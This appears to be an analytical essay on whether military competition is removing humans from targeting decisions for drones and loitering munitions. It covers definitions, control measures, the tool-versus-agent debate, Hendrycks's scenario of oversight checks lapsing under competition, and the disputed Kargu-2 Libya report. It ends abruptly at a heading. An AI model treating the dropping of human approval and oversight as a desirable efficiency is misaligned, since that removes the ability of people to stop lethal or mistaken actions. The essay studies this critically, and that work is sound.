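# Has competitive pressure eroded human control over armed drones and loitering munitions?

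## Armed drones, loitering munitions and what human control means

An armed drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, armed drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. People on the ground still control most of them over a radio link, but software has taken over parts of the work. The argument about human control is over who decides what the weapon hits and whether anybody can stop it once it is on its way. Some writers on AI predicted that competition between armies would push humans out, because waiting for a person's answer makes a weapon slower than those that act without one.

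### Three kinds of aircraft

The best-known armed drone is the American MQ-9 Reaper, a reusable aircraft that fires missiles and flies home. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 such munitions, puts the price of some Reapers at about $32 million. A loitering munition carries its warhead inside its body. It waits over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. The small American Switchblade 300 probably costs around $50,000, though one estimate is as low as $6,000, and at that price an infantry platoon can have its own air support. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a shorter article for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, reports that the models built for use against people can stay up for 15 minutes to six hours and reach 5 to 50 kilometres.

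Like guided missiles, loitering munitions destroy themselves on impact. A crew normally fires a missile at a target it has already located, but it can launch a loitering munition to search for one, without knowing where or when the munition will strike.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone whose pilot sees through its camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study based on dozens of interviews, describes how Ukrainian units refit one airframe for different jobs. They can attach an explosive to fly it one way into a target, a release mechanism to make it a bomber, or sensors to make it a scout. The term "FPV" therefore describes how a person flies the drone and gives little indication of its task. An FPV drone on a one-way trip is close to a very cheap loitering munition. If it is flown by hand,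 it needs its radio link all the way to the target. Electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of radio and satellite signals, can cut that link, and the drone then usually falls or drifts off course.

### One attack, step by step

The Harop is a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). In the maker's account, which Bode and Watts reproduce, the crew programs a waiting area before launch, and the Harop flies there by itself and circles. An operator then directs it towards a likely spot and searches the video for a target (find), works out what the object on the screen is (identify), chooses which object to attack (select), and gives the order (approve). The munition then tracks the target and dives without further help (steer). If a civilian enters the picture, the operator can call off the dive and try again with the same munition (abort). Afterwards, somebody has to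 find out whether the strike worked (assess). The explosion destroys the Harop's camera, so this takes another drone or a person who can see the site.

With the Harop, one person selects and approves a target in a single act. When software proposes the target instead, a person only approves or rejects it. That person may know much less about the scene than someone who searched the video from the start, and may have only a few seconds to answer.

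With a hand-flown FPV drone, a crew shares the same steps. CSIS counts three to six people for one drone hitting one target: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Two older weapons are at the opposite extreme. The Harpy, also made by IAI, hunts radars. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects ships against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy, it can by itself search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and check whether it has destroyed them.

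| Step | Hand-flown FPV drone | Harop | Harpy | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew | Operator, on video | Machine, within a preset area | Machine |
| Identify | Crew | Operator | Machine, by radar frequency | Machine |
| Select | Crew | Operator | Machine | Machine |
| Approve | Commander | Operator | Nobody, for the single target | Nobody, for the single target |
| Steer | Pilot | Machine, in the dive | Machine | Machine |
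| Abort | Pilot, while the link holds | Operator, while the link holds | Machine, if the radar goes silent | Machine; the crew can also switch it off |
| Assess | Another drone or observer | Another drone or observer | Another drone or observer | Machine |

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. A human is *on the loop* when the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can approve or stop the attack. Bode and Watts found that most makers of loitering munitions say their products keep a human in the loop.

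American policy instead draws the line at target selection. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Engagement means the attack, from the commitment to strike until impact. A drone that steers itself through the last kilometre to a tank chosen by a soldier, a function engineers call terminal guidance, is therefore still semi-autonomous. A weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous even if a supervisor is ready to stop it throughout.

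The two vocabularies match only roughly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, examines cases where they conflict. The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out an entire mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator *on* the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision once an Altius has identified a potential target, which puts the human *in* the loop. The Altius looks autonomous based on its engineering but semi-autonomous based on how crews reportedly use it. The analysis concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether someone chooses to let it act.

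That seems right to me as a reading of the definitions, but it has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants evidence.

Outsiders can learn little about doctrine or software settings from wreckage or brochures, so they can often establish a weapon's capabilities without knowing which ones its crew allowed it to use.

Even "in the loop" has two meanings. Bode and Watts use a five-level scale based on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which places a person who approves targets identified by the system only *on* the loop. To be *in* the loop, the person must deliberate about the target or at least choose one from a list. The Altius operator who makes the final decision would therefore be in the loop in one sense but only on the loop by this scale.

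Groups of targets raise another difficulty. The Pentagon allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt them one by one, because a human did select them, but as a formation that no longer exists. The analysis also treats it as unsettled whether a category as broad as "any armored vehicle" could count as a group. The directive does not resolve the case of the scattered formation, but it is clearer about broad categories than the analysis suggests, since its glossary excludes general classes of target and even a particular model of tank.

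Sources also use the word "autonomous" differently. CSIS maintains that no one has fielded end-to-end autonomy on a drone, while *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets without a human triggering each shot. These claims can both be true because CSIS means a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and works out how to strike it, and the Pentagon's test is much less demanding. But the CSIS paper also describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that no one has. The paper would also widen the definition to include software that assigns targets to many drones at once. Ukraine, where much of the evidence comes from, had no legal definition when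 CSIS did its earlier study, and Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned.

### Four measures of control

These labels are too loose to show whether human control has grown or shrunk, but four narrower measures can, at least roughly. They fit the concern of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2020) and the International Committee of the Red Cross that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences.

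*Who selects the target* comes first because it distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. A person may select a specific object, or may select only a category and a place and leave the choice of individual targets to software.

*How late a human can abort* varies even among weapons whose targets a person selects. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, according to Just Security, and operators gave up control only at the final dive. Aborting also requires a working link. If jamming cuts the link two kilometres from the target, the operator can't stop the attack after that, even if the manual gives a later abort point.

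The larger the area a weapon may search and the longer it may search, the more can change between the human decision and the explosion. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons built to destroy air defence sites. The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles before impact. The Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles, so its crew has to foresee events about 33 times as far ahead. A civilian convoy that was nowhere near the site at launch could arrive during that search. IAI, the Harpy's manufacturer, now advertises nine hours.

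*The number of weapons one person supervises* affects how much attention each attack gets. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one operator can effectively control ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. By comparison, a single FPV strike involves three to six people. Bode and Watts warn that an operator could be cognitively overloaded and have little or no time to review a target.

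These measures can change independently. A Harop can circle for hours while a person still selects the target, and terminal guidance may make the last moment for an abort earlier without changing how the target is selected. The measures also don't capture how well the operator understood what was on the screen. An operator who approves whatever the software proposes scores the same on all four as one who checks every target carefully.

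### Control before AI

Machines began taking over steps of an attack long before the current AI boom. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), the Cold War air defence network SAGE at first helped operators order the right defences against a target, and could later send updates directly to the "shooters" with no person in between. The Phalanx close-in weapon system was tested aboard USS Bigelow in 1977 and entered production the next year, according to the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. It was automated for speed. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes a threat seconds from impact and a response faster than human reaction.

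People still kept a fair amount of control over such defences. *Increasing complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that the user knows roughly where force will occur and is close enough to notice a change and switch the system off. The targets, munitions in the sky, are also simple.

The Harpy has a simple target, enemy radar, but can attack it without direct supervision. IAI developed it in the 1980s and 1990s, and China, India, South Korea and Turkey bought versions of it. The crew sets a search area and a list of radar frequencies. The Harpy then flies there, searches for a matching signal and can home in on the source. If the radar shuts down, it can break off and resume circling. People decide to destroy any enemy radar in that area during those hours, and the machine selects which one to attack. IAI's current sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls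 it "fully autonomous", and IAI advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode, so the evidence for this baseline is stronger on what armies bought than on how they used it.

Later designs gave the operator more to do. IAI added a data link to the Harpy in the early 2000s so that a person could designate targets remotely, and in 2009 it unveiled the Harop, which has a camera and a human operator. For the Mini Harpy of 2019, Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* reports the company's assurance that operators keep control up to the last moment and can stop the attack at any stage. A change in targets probably explains much of this shift. Software can match a radar's signal against a list, but a truck or a man with a rifle emits no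 comparable signal, and for a long time only people could reliably identify one by sight.

Humans therefore already lacked full control over target selection decades ago, when the targets were incoming missiles and, at least by design, radars. Control has eroded since then if machines now select vehicles and people in the same way, if operators lose the ability to abort at an earlier point in the attack, or if each operator watches more weapons over wider areas. The targets have already changed. Of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts catalogued, makers designed 14 for use against people and advertise 18 for populated areas, though most makers still say a human authorises the strike.

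## The argument that competition pushes humans out of the decision

The prediction about competition applies well beyond special cases like the Phalanx and the Harpy. If a weapon that waits for a person to decide loses to one that doesn't, even armies that want to keep people in control will have to give up some of that control. The idea comes from a broader debate about whether people could keep very capable AI software in a purely advisory role.

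### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One objection, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow, change or ignore that route.

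*Tools versus agents*, a post discussing Karnofsky's critique, quotes his definitions of the two kinds of program. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the result for its user, including A's probable consequences and the alternatives, while an agent executes A. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, so whoever could build the agent could offer the tool instead. He expected tools to be much safer and still extremely useful.

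Software that draws a box around a truck on a drone operator's screen is a tool in this sense, but it becomes an agent if it also starts the dive. The calculation can be identical in both cases, and the only difference may be whether the operator has to click before the drone dives.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that people could build such tools but wouldn't keep using them. Part of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even infinitely fast software can make the whole process only twice as fast. As the software improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay. Removing that person can then be worthwhile even if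 the replacement is worse in many respects.

Amdahl's law also limits the argument, though Gwern does not dwell on this limit. Removing a step from a process saves at most the time that step takes. If an FPV drone needs ten minutes to reach its target area and a commander needs ten seconds to approve the strike, removing the commander shortens the attack by less than 2 percent.

People can also drop out of the decision because their involvement makes the result worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as a mouse slip. People now mainly prepare the openings.

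Gwern also argues that software learns better when it can act, because it can choose its own data and test hypotheses. This matters more to AI developers than to an army deciding whether to keep an approval step, since engineers can train target-recognition software on recorded video whether or not a person approved the strike.

The essay applies the economic argument directly to American drones. Gwern argues that the Air Force was struggling to hire and keep enough pilots, that operational pressure was turning overseers into rubber stamps, and that the Pentagon was sliding towards fully autonomous drone warfare. The evidence is mostly press articles, so the argument is better read as a forecast than as a finding. Gwern concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and the risk of someone hacking a whole fleet could slow or stop the change, but insists that the pressure will always be there,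 which is nearly impossible to refute because the forecast has no date.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how control could disappear without anybody deciding to remove it. Natural selection needs variation, retention of what came before, and differences in how fast variants spread. Imitation is enough for retention, even without reproduction. In Hendrycks's scenario, overseers check an AI's output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, organisations drop the checks to save effort, and any that keep checking lose out to their competitors.

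Armies could fit this pattern, because units differ in how strictly they require human approval, and commanders keep and copy what works. But selection needs many rounds of competition, and an army at peace gets very few. A long war with thousands of strikes a week comes much closer to what Hendrycks assumes.

Part of the forecast has held up for commercial software. "Aren't AIs just tools?", a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the leading laboratories are deliberately building agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. Armies differ from those users because a faulty agent with a warhead can kill the people who launched it.

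### Speed in war

American officers usually discuss speed in terms of the OODA loop, a model by John Boyd, a fighter pilot who became a military theorist. In the loop, a fighter observes, orients (makes sense of what is happening), decides and acts. Whoever completes it sooner has a time advantage and can change the situation again before the opponent has reacted to the last change. For two generations, the loop has shaped how the American military thinks about decisions, according to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal.

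Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, predicted that weapons would gain a time advantage by deciding on board. A remotely controlled drone has to send its picture to an operator and wait for a command. They put the communication delay at up to a few seconds and human deliberation at a few minutes. A drone that decides on board avoids both, and they considered this a much more important benefit than protection from jamming. They mainly had in mind fast jets and swarms fighting one another, where both sides move quickly, which is very different from an FPV drone hunting a parked truck.

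Their paper also quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events move faster than human reactions. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes the resulting cycle, in which AI speeds up combat, people find it harder to keep pace, and armies hand over more decisions to AI, which speeds up combat again.

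Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind its first policy on autonomous weapons, made the argument widely known with his book *Army of None*. In the slides of a talk, Scharre (2018) gives speed and loss of communications as the two reasons to take a human out of the decision, though he concedes that no machine will match the breadth and flexibility of human thinking for the foreseeable future. In Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), the transcript of another talk, he considers a drone whose communications link the enemy has jammed. Its programmers must decide in advance whether it flies home, takes pictures, attacks targets a person has already chosen, or attacks something new, such as a mobile missile launcher.

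Scharre still held to the argument in October 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He warned of an "arms race in speed" that could push armies to automate even if they are uncomfortable with it. But he thought the change would be slow, with isolated uses of autonomous weapons likely within five to ten years, wider use within 15 to 20, and something like "hyperwar", in which the fighting outpaces human control, only after 30 or 40. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) traces a similar idea, the "battlefield singularity", to Chinese military academics.

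Altmann and Sauer see instability as the greater danger. Two swarms facing each other in a crisis would have to respond to signs of attack within a split second. A battle could start because software misclassified a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame. When trading programs set off the "flash crash" of May 2010, automatic circuit breakers halted the market, but no authority can suspend a war. If Altmann and Sauer are right, each army could gain from greater speed while both become less safe.

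### Three invented examples

The figures in these examples do not come from any real weapon or battle. They make it easier to see how strong the pressure could be and what it depends on.

Suppose targets appear and then vanish behind cover, and the time each one stays exposed follows an exponential distribution with a mean of T seconds. A target that has been visible for a minute is then as likely to vanish in the next second as one that has just appeared. A weapon that needs h seconds from sighting to impact reaches a share exp(−h/T) of targets before they vanish.

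| Mean exposure | 10-second cycle, with human approval | 1-second cycle, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 85% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 14% | 82% |

When targets are exposed for one minute, removing the human from the decision raises the number that can be attacked in time by about a sixth. When they are exposed for five seconds, it multiplies that number by six. In the five-second case, the machine could be right about its targets only a sixth as often as the person and still hit as many valid targets, but this comparison ignores mistaken strikes.

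This assumes the weapon is already in position. If it needs another 60 seconds to fly there, the shares for one-minute exposures fall to 31% and 36%, and with five-second exposures both weapons miss almost every target. Saving nine seconds matters most when a munition is already overhead or when the target is flying towards the defender.

The risk of losing the link to the operator creates a different kind of pressure to let drones select their own targets. In a hypothetical example, a guided drone needs a person to select its target but no help afterwards, and it hits 50% of selected targets. If the link fails before selection, the sortie fails. A self-selecting drone works the same way while its link holds, but if the link fails before selection, it searches alone and hits a target 30% of the time. If this happens in a share q of sorties, the guided drone succeeds in 0.5 × (1 − q) of all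 sorties, and the self-selecting drone succeeds in 0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q.

| Link fails before selection | Guided drone | Self-selecting drone |
|---|---|---|
| In 10% of sorties | 45% | 48% |
| In 40% of sorties | 30% | 42% |

In both rows, the machine is less accurate than the person. It still helps, because a drone that loses its link would otherwise hit nothing. An army may not change its rules for three extra hits per hundred sorties, but it might for twelve. The figures don't show whether the other 28 drones that search alone crash into a field or hit a tractor.

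How much an army gains by letting drones select their own targets depends largely on when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Suppose the link fails in 40% of sorties, and in three-quarters of those the operator has already selected a target. A hand-flown drone that hits half its targets when the link works would succeed in 30% of sorties. Terminal guidance, which steers the drone to the target the operator selected, would raise that to 45%. Letting the drone select its own target would add only three more points. The army could therefore recover most of the hits it loses to jamming and still leave target selection to people.

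In the last example, two armies each choose whether to keep human control or automate. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the army that chooses the row.

| | Rival keeps control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Automate** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, an army gets one more point by automating, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Both armies therefore automate and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

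An army's own machines can also make errors, such as striking its own troops, and these lower the payoff from automating. If they lower it by more than 1, keeping control becomes the better choice. More reliable machines can therefore make the dilemma worse, because they remove a reason to keep control. Harm to civilians from these errors enters the calculation only if the army faces consequences for it from a court, an ally or its own standards.

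Work's remarks suggest a different game, because he described a country that would rather keep control and would reconsider only if a rival gave it up. If the payoff for automating alone were 2.5 instead of 4, an army would keep control for as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. Restraint could then last, but each side would need some way to check on the other. Altmann and Sauer explain that this is hard because the difference between a human-controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be one checkbox in the software.

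### Four predictions

If the argument is right, autonomy should spread first where a delay or a lost link matters most. This is consistent with missile defence, which armed forces automated for speed decades ago. Drones should gain autonomy in heavily jammed sectors before lightly jammed ones, and against moving targets before parked ones. It would count against the argument if crews with reliable links and plenty of time were the first to hand target selection to software.

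If competition is pushing humans out of the decision, practice should also change before the rules do. A crew suffers the consequences of a failed sortie the same day, while lawyers and diplomats need years to change a text. Hendrycks's scenario suggests the same order, because checks can lapse while the rule requiring them remains in force. Official policy may still require human judgement after operators have started approving everything the software proposes. The opposite pattern would be permissive rules and crews who still insist on choosing each target themselves.

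If the argument is right, rivals should copy each other. Altmann and Sauer thought that if one leading state deployed autonomous weapons, others would very probably follow, since software is easy to copy and steal. The same function appearing on both sides of a front is weak evidence of copying, because two armies facing the same jamming could develop it independently. Captured hardware, stolen code or a program launched in response to the enemy's would be better evidence.

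The last prediction is that limits will fail if they would take an advantage away from someone. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading powers to restrict encounters between swarms and to exempt targets such as nuclear weapons from attack. They judged it unlikely because the states would lose too much capability. They still recommended a binding ban, with tamper-resistant records of who selected each target, and pointed to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a model. That ban is a counterexample to the prediction only if armies badly wanted the lasers, since otherwise they gave up little by accepting it.

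### Jamming, operators and price

Competition can remove humans from the decision for reasons that have little to do with how fast they decide. The narrow form of the tool-to-agent argument is that humans are removed because they take too long. The broader form is that competition erodes human control by whatever route offers an advantage. Removing humans because of jamming, a shortage of operators or falling prices would fit the broader form but would not support the narrow one.

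| Explanation | What it should change first | What should reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Approval of each attack | Targets that stay exposed longer |
| Jamming | Steering, then target selection | A link the enemy cannot cut |
| Operator shortage | Weapons per person | More trained crews |
| Price | Selection by cheap, expendable weapons | Dearer or scarcer munitions |

Jamming is the reason for automation that is easiest to confuse with speed, because an enemy causes both problems and the same software can solve both. A crew that handed steering to software because of jamming has little reason to leave it there once it gets a reliable connection, but a better link changes little if the problem was human slowness.

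Operators are in short supply because each drone needs its own. Scharre gave a round figure of 10,000 drones on the front lines in Ukraine, which need 10,000 people to fly them. With autonomy, one person could launch a swarm of 100 and might still choose every target, one after another. The shortage first increases the number of weapons each person supervises, and it may not change how targets are selected for some time.

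Price matters partly because software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. Price also determines whether an army can afford to let a weapon search for targets that may not be there. In the 1980s the US Navy had a Tomahawk anti-ship missile that could fly a search pattern over the horizon and find Soviet ships by itself. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. People familiar with the missile told Scharre that it was expensive and could not be reused, so crews, who had only a few, saw little point in firing one without knowing where the enemy was.

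Scharre thinks drones change that calculation because they can return if they find nothing. A very cheap munition has much the same effect, since losing it matters less. The Tomahawk case is evidence against the claim that militaries adopt autonomy as soon as they can build it. It is weaker evidence against the claim that competition pushes humans out of the decision, because the Navy gave up the missile as its main rival was collapsing.

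Crews would provide evidence against the narrow argument if they let software finish attacks where communication links break but took back control where the links hold. The broader argument would be doubtful if armies in a long, closely fought war had software that selected targets tolerably well and stood to gain from using it, but still kept people involved in selecting targets. The war in Ukraine comes close to testing the broader argument, but only if the software is good enough.

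### Objections

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of AI services rather than the usual single rational agent. In Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. An army could use one program to detect vehicles, another to track them and a third to plan routes, with people connecting the programs. A reply titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that tools may be key components of safe systems, but that agents built with the same methods are still a danger.

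Even if Drexler's point is correct, it offers little protection where weapons are concerned. The Harpy did not require anything like a general agent, and neither does joining a detector to a tracker. The AI industry could consist entirely of narrow services, and some weapons could still attack without anyone's approval.

The more serious objection is that commanders want control for their own purposes. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which the political scientist analyses autonomous weapons through two features, their potential for greater speed and for less human control over battlefield choices. An officer who gains speed may have to give up some control. Altmann and Sauer concede that machines could kill friendly troops faster than anyone could step in, which gives armies a reason to keep a person as a fail-safe. Patriot air defence batteries were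 involved in such friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Scharre reports a strong belief among senior American officers that humans should stay in the loop, although official policy does not require it.

One reply, suggested by Gwern's chess players, is that as programs improve, the human check adds more errors than it catches. But chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, whereas an enemy in war will try to fool the software. Scharre worries that a system can do well in testing and then fail against an opponent who behaves in ways nobody tested. Reliability is therefore harder to establish in war than in chess, and militaries can remain cautious even after a system tests well. They may stop being cautious after a year of uneventful use, which is all that Hendrycks's scenario requires.

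AI can also save time without replacing the person who decides. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expected well-used automation in nuclear operations to give decision-makers more time in a crisis. They also warned that the need to fight at machine speed, together with people's tendency to trust automation too readily, could cause unintended escalation. Automation could save time in a drone attack too. Suppose that, in the invented ten-second cycle, finding and identifying the target takes eight seconds and approving it takes two. If software cuts the eight seconds to one, the weapon catches 55% of the five-second targets instead of 14%, with the approval step intact. Removing the person as well would raise this to 82%. The temptation to remove the person is still real, but much smaller than a comparison of 14% with 82% suggests.

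Other critics think the argument misreads Boyd. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, objects that applying the loop to AI with an emphasis on speed ignores its limitations. Johnson argues that the spread of military AI makes human involvement more important. Some critics cited in an article for CSIS find the loop itself too simple and see little use for it beyond air-to-air combat. War Room warned in 2026 that the American military, in its rush to act faster than the enemy, may be dismantling the decision model behind its original advantage. The evidence for the value of speed may also be weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* criticizes four futuristic war games its author attended for assuming that value instead of testing it.

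These criticisms apply most strongly to commanders planning a battle. A munition needs fairly little information about its surroundings to attack a tank, but more to attack a person. Scharre gives the example of someone holding an object in a dark alley. Software may soon be better than a soldier at telling a rifle from a rake, but whether a man with a rifle is a fighter depends on local custom, on what he did a few minutes earlier, and on whether people there carry guns to protect themselves from thieves. Speed should therefore favour autonomy against vehicles well before it does so against people, unless armies stop caring whether the people they attack are fighters.

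Institutions can also keep humans in place for reasons unrelated to performance. The US Air Force and the US Army flew nearly the same drones, made by the same company. The Air Force, where being a pilot is central to a career, had its crews wear flight suits and sit at cockpit-like consoles. The Army called its crews operators, automated take-off and landing earlier and was more open to having one person control several aircraft. Both services faced the same competition from foreign rivals, so it cannot explain the difference. Scharre counts such professional identities among the reasons adoption will take decades, but he also calls what works on the battlefield "the ultimate arbiter". Neither service was fighting an enemy that could take advantage if it was slow.

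## Reports from Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Armies used loitering munitions in two wars in 2020, and in both they faced an enemy who could take advantage of any delay. In Libya, United Nations investigators described some of the weapons as autonomous but published very little evidence for it. In Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenia and Azerbaijan both claimed, there is plenty of film of the attacks but little sign that the weapons chose their own targets.

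### Two sentences about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition with four rotors, built by the Turkish state-owned company STM. According to Bode and Watts, it has a range of 10 kilometres and can fly for 30 minutes. The claim that it autonomously attacked soldiers in Libya comes from two sentences in the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The Panel monitored UN sanctions, so it mainly investigated who had broken the arms embargo and how. The two sentences appear in a short section on how the illegal shipments had changed the war.

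At the end of 2019, forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar controlled the roads into Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised government. Turkey then sent warships, air defences, advisers and drones to support the government, which went on the offensive on 27 March 2020. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" then attacked Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The only such system it named was the Kargu-2, though it also mentioned other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called, in effect, a "fire, forget and find" capability.

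These words describe the weapons' setup. The Panel did not write that the link was off during any attack, or that software selected a target. A munition can also work without a link because its operator selected the target or entered coordinates beforehand. Only the word "find" suggests a search by the machine. The "or" also leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone hit any given convoy.

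The Panel did not say where the attacks took place or how many Kargus were used. WRVO (2021), an American public radio station, was among the outlets that dated the fighting to March 2020. But the offensive began only on 27 March, and the Panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May, so the Panel's two sentences may summarise weeks of fighting instead of one incident.

The Panel also did not write that anyone died in an autonomous attack, which WRVO and Al-Monitor both noticed at the time. Several later accounts mention "significant casualties", a phrase from the Panel's next paragraph. The Verge applied it to Haftar's forces, and Brookings wrote of a convoy attack that caused significant casualties. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the Verge article for law students. The Panel used the phrase to describe equipment losses, though soldiers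 may well have died. It was referring to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, which suffered losses even when their crews tracked targets by camera to avoid jamming.

The evidence behind the claim is hard to trace. A single footnote for the whole section lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published policy papers, social media commentary and the Panel's own analysis. Nothing links any of these sources to the sentence about programming. The experts travelled to Libya in late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli, and Turkey gave them no detailed answers about its arms supplies. For the Kargu-2, they cite an annex that consists of a one-page infographic, the format they used to document breaches of the embargo. To prove a breach, they only had to show that the munition had reached Libya.

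The same list of deliveries to the government's side includes a Harpy, an Israeli munition that seeks out radars. The Panel used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the plural and did not apply "fire, forget and find" to one type only. The phrase fits the Harpy at least as well as the Kargu-2, so part of the passage could describe a kind of autonomy that was already decades old. This is only a possibility, because the Panel did not report how anyone used the Harpy either.

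### What STM advertised and what it denied

STM had good commercial reasons to make the Kargu-2 sound autonomous before 2021 and equally good reasons to make it sound less autonomous afterwards. In a promotional video from April 2018, which Bode and Watts describe, the company called it an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone". In the video, software appears to detect a parked pick-up truck, which the munition then strikes. STM also promised autonomous "fire-and-forget" attacks, but the operator entered the target's coordinates for these, so a person still chose the place. *Possible First Use of AI-Armed Drones Triggers Alarm Bells* (Dettmer, 2021) reports that STM told Turkish media in 2020 that its drones had facial recognition.

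After the Panel's report made headlines, STM stopped calling the munition autonomous and wrote that an operator performs the entire strike. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said in an interview with Nikkei Asia, relayed by EurAsian Times, that a person presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. He said the software was for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. A company spokesperson called the information in the Panel's report "speculative, unverified". Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed how it described the munition without changing the munition itself.

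Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the story, but he cited a rule for the weapon's users rather than the technical limit that Güleryüz had described. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he says that it is technologically possible for Turkey to field such a capability, but that Turkey never engages a target it has not identified with complete certainty. He may have meant that the Kargu-2 could already attack by itself or only that engineers could add the function.

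Later accounts have not confirmed the Panel's claim. Bode and Watts still found it unclear in 2023 whether anyone had used the autonomous mode. In *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, Federico Borsari points out that the Panel offered no evidence for its claim. He also cites an engineer who had worked on the Kargu and said privately in October 2023 that its programming does not allow attacks without human supervision. The engineer is unnamed and not a neutral witness, though the statement agrees with STM's public position.

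STM returned to its earlier wording in 2025, when it advertised a Kargu that homes in on radio signals as "fully autonomous". In the same press release, it described a test in which the drone dived on the position of an FPV pilot "under operator control". STM evidently considers the two phrases compatible, so its 2018 advertising is weaker evidence of autonomous target selection than it first appears.

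### How others read the passage

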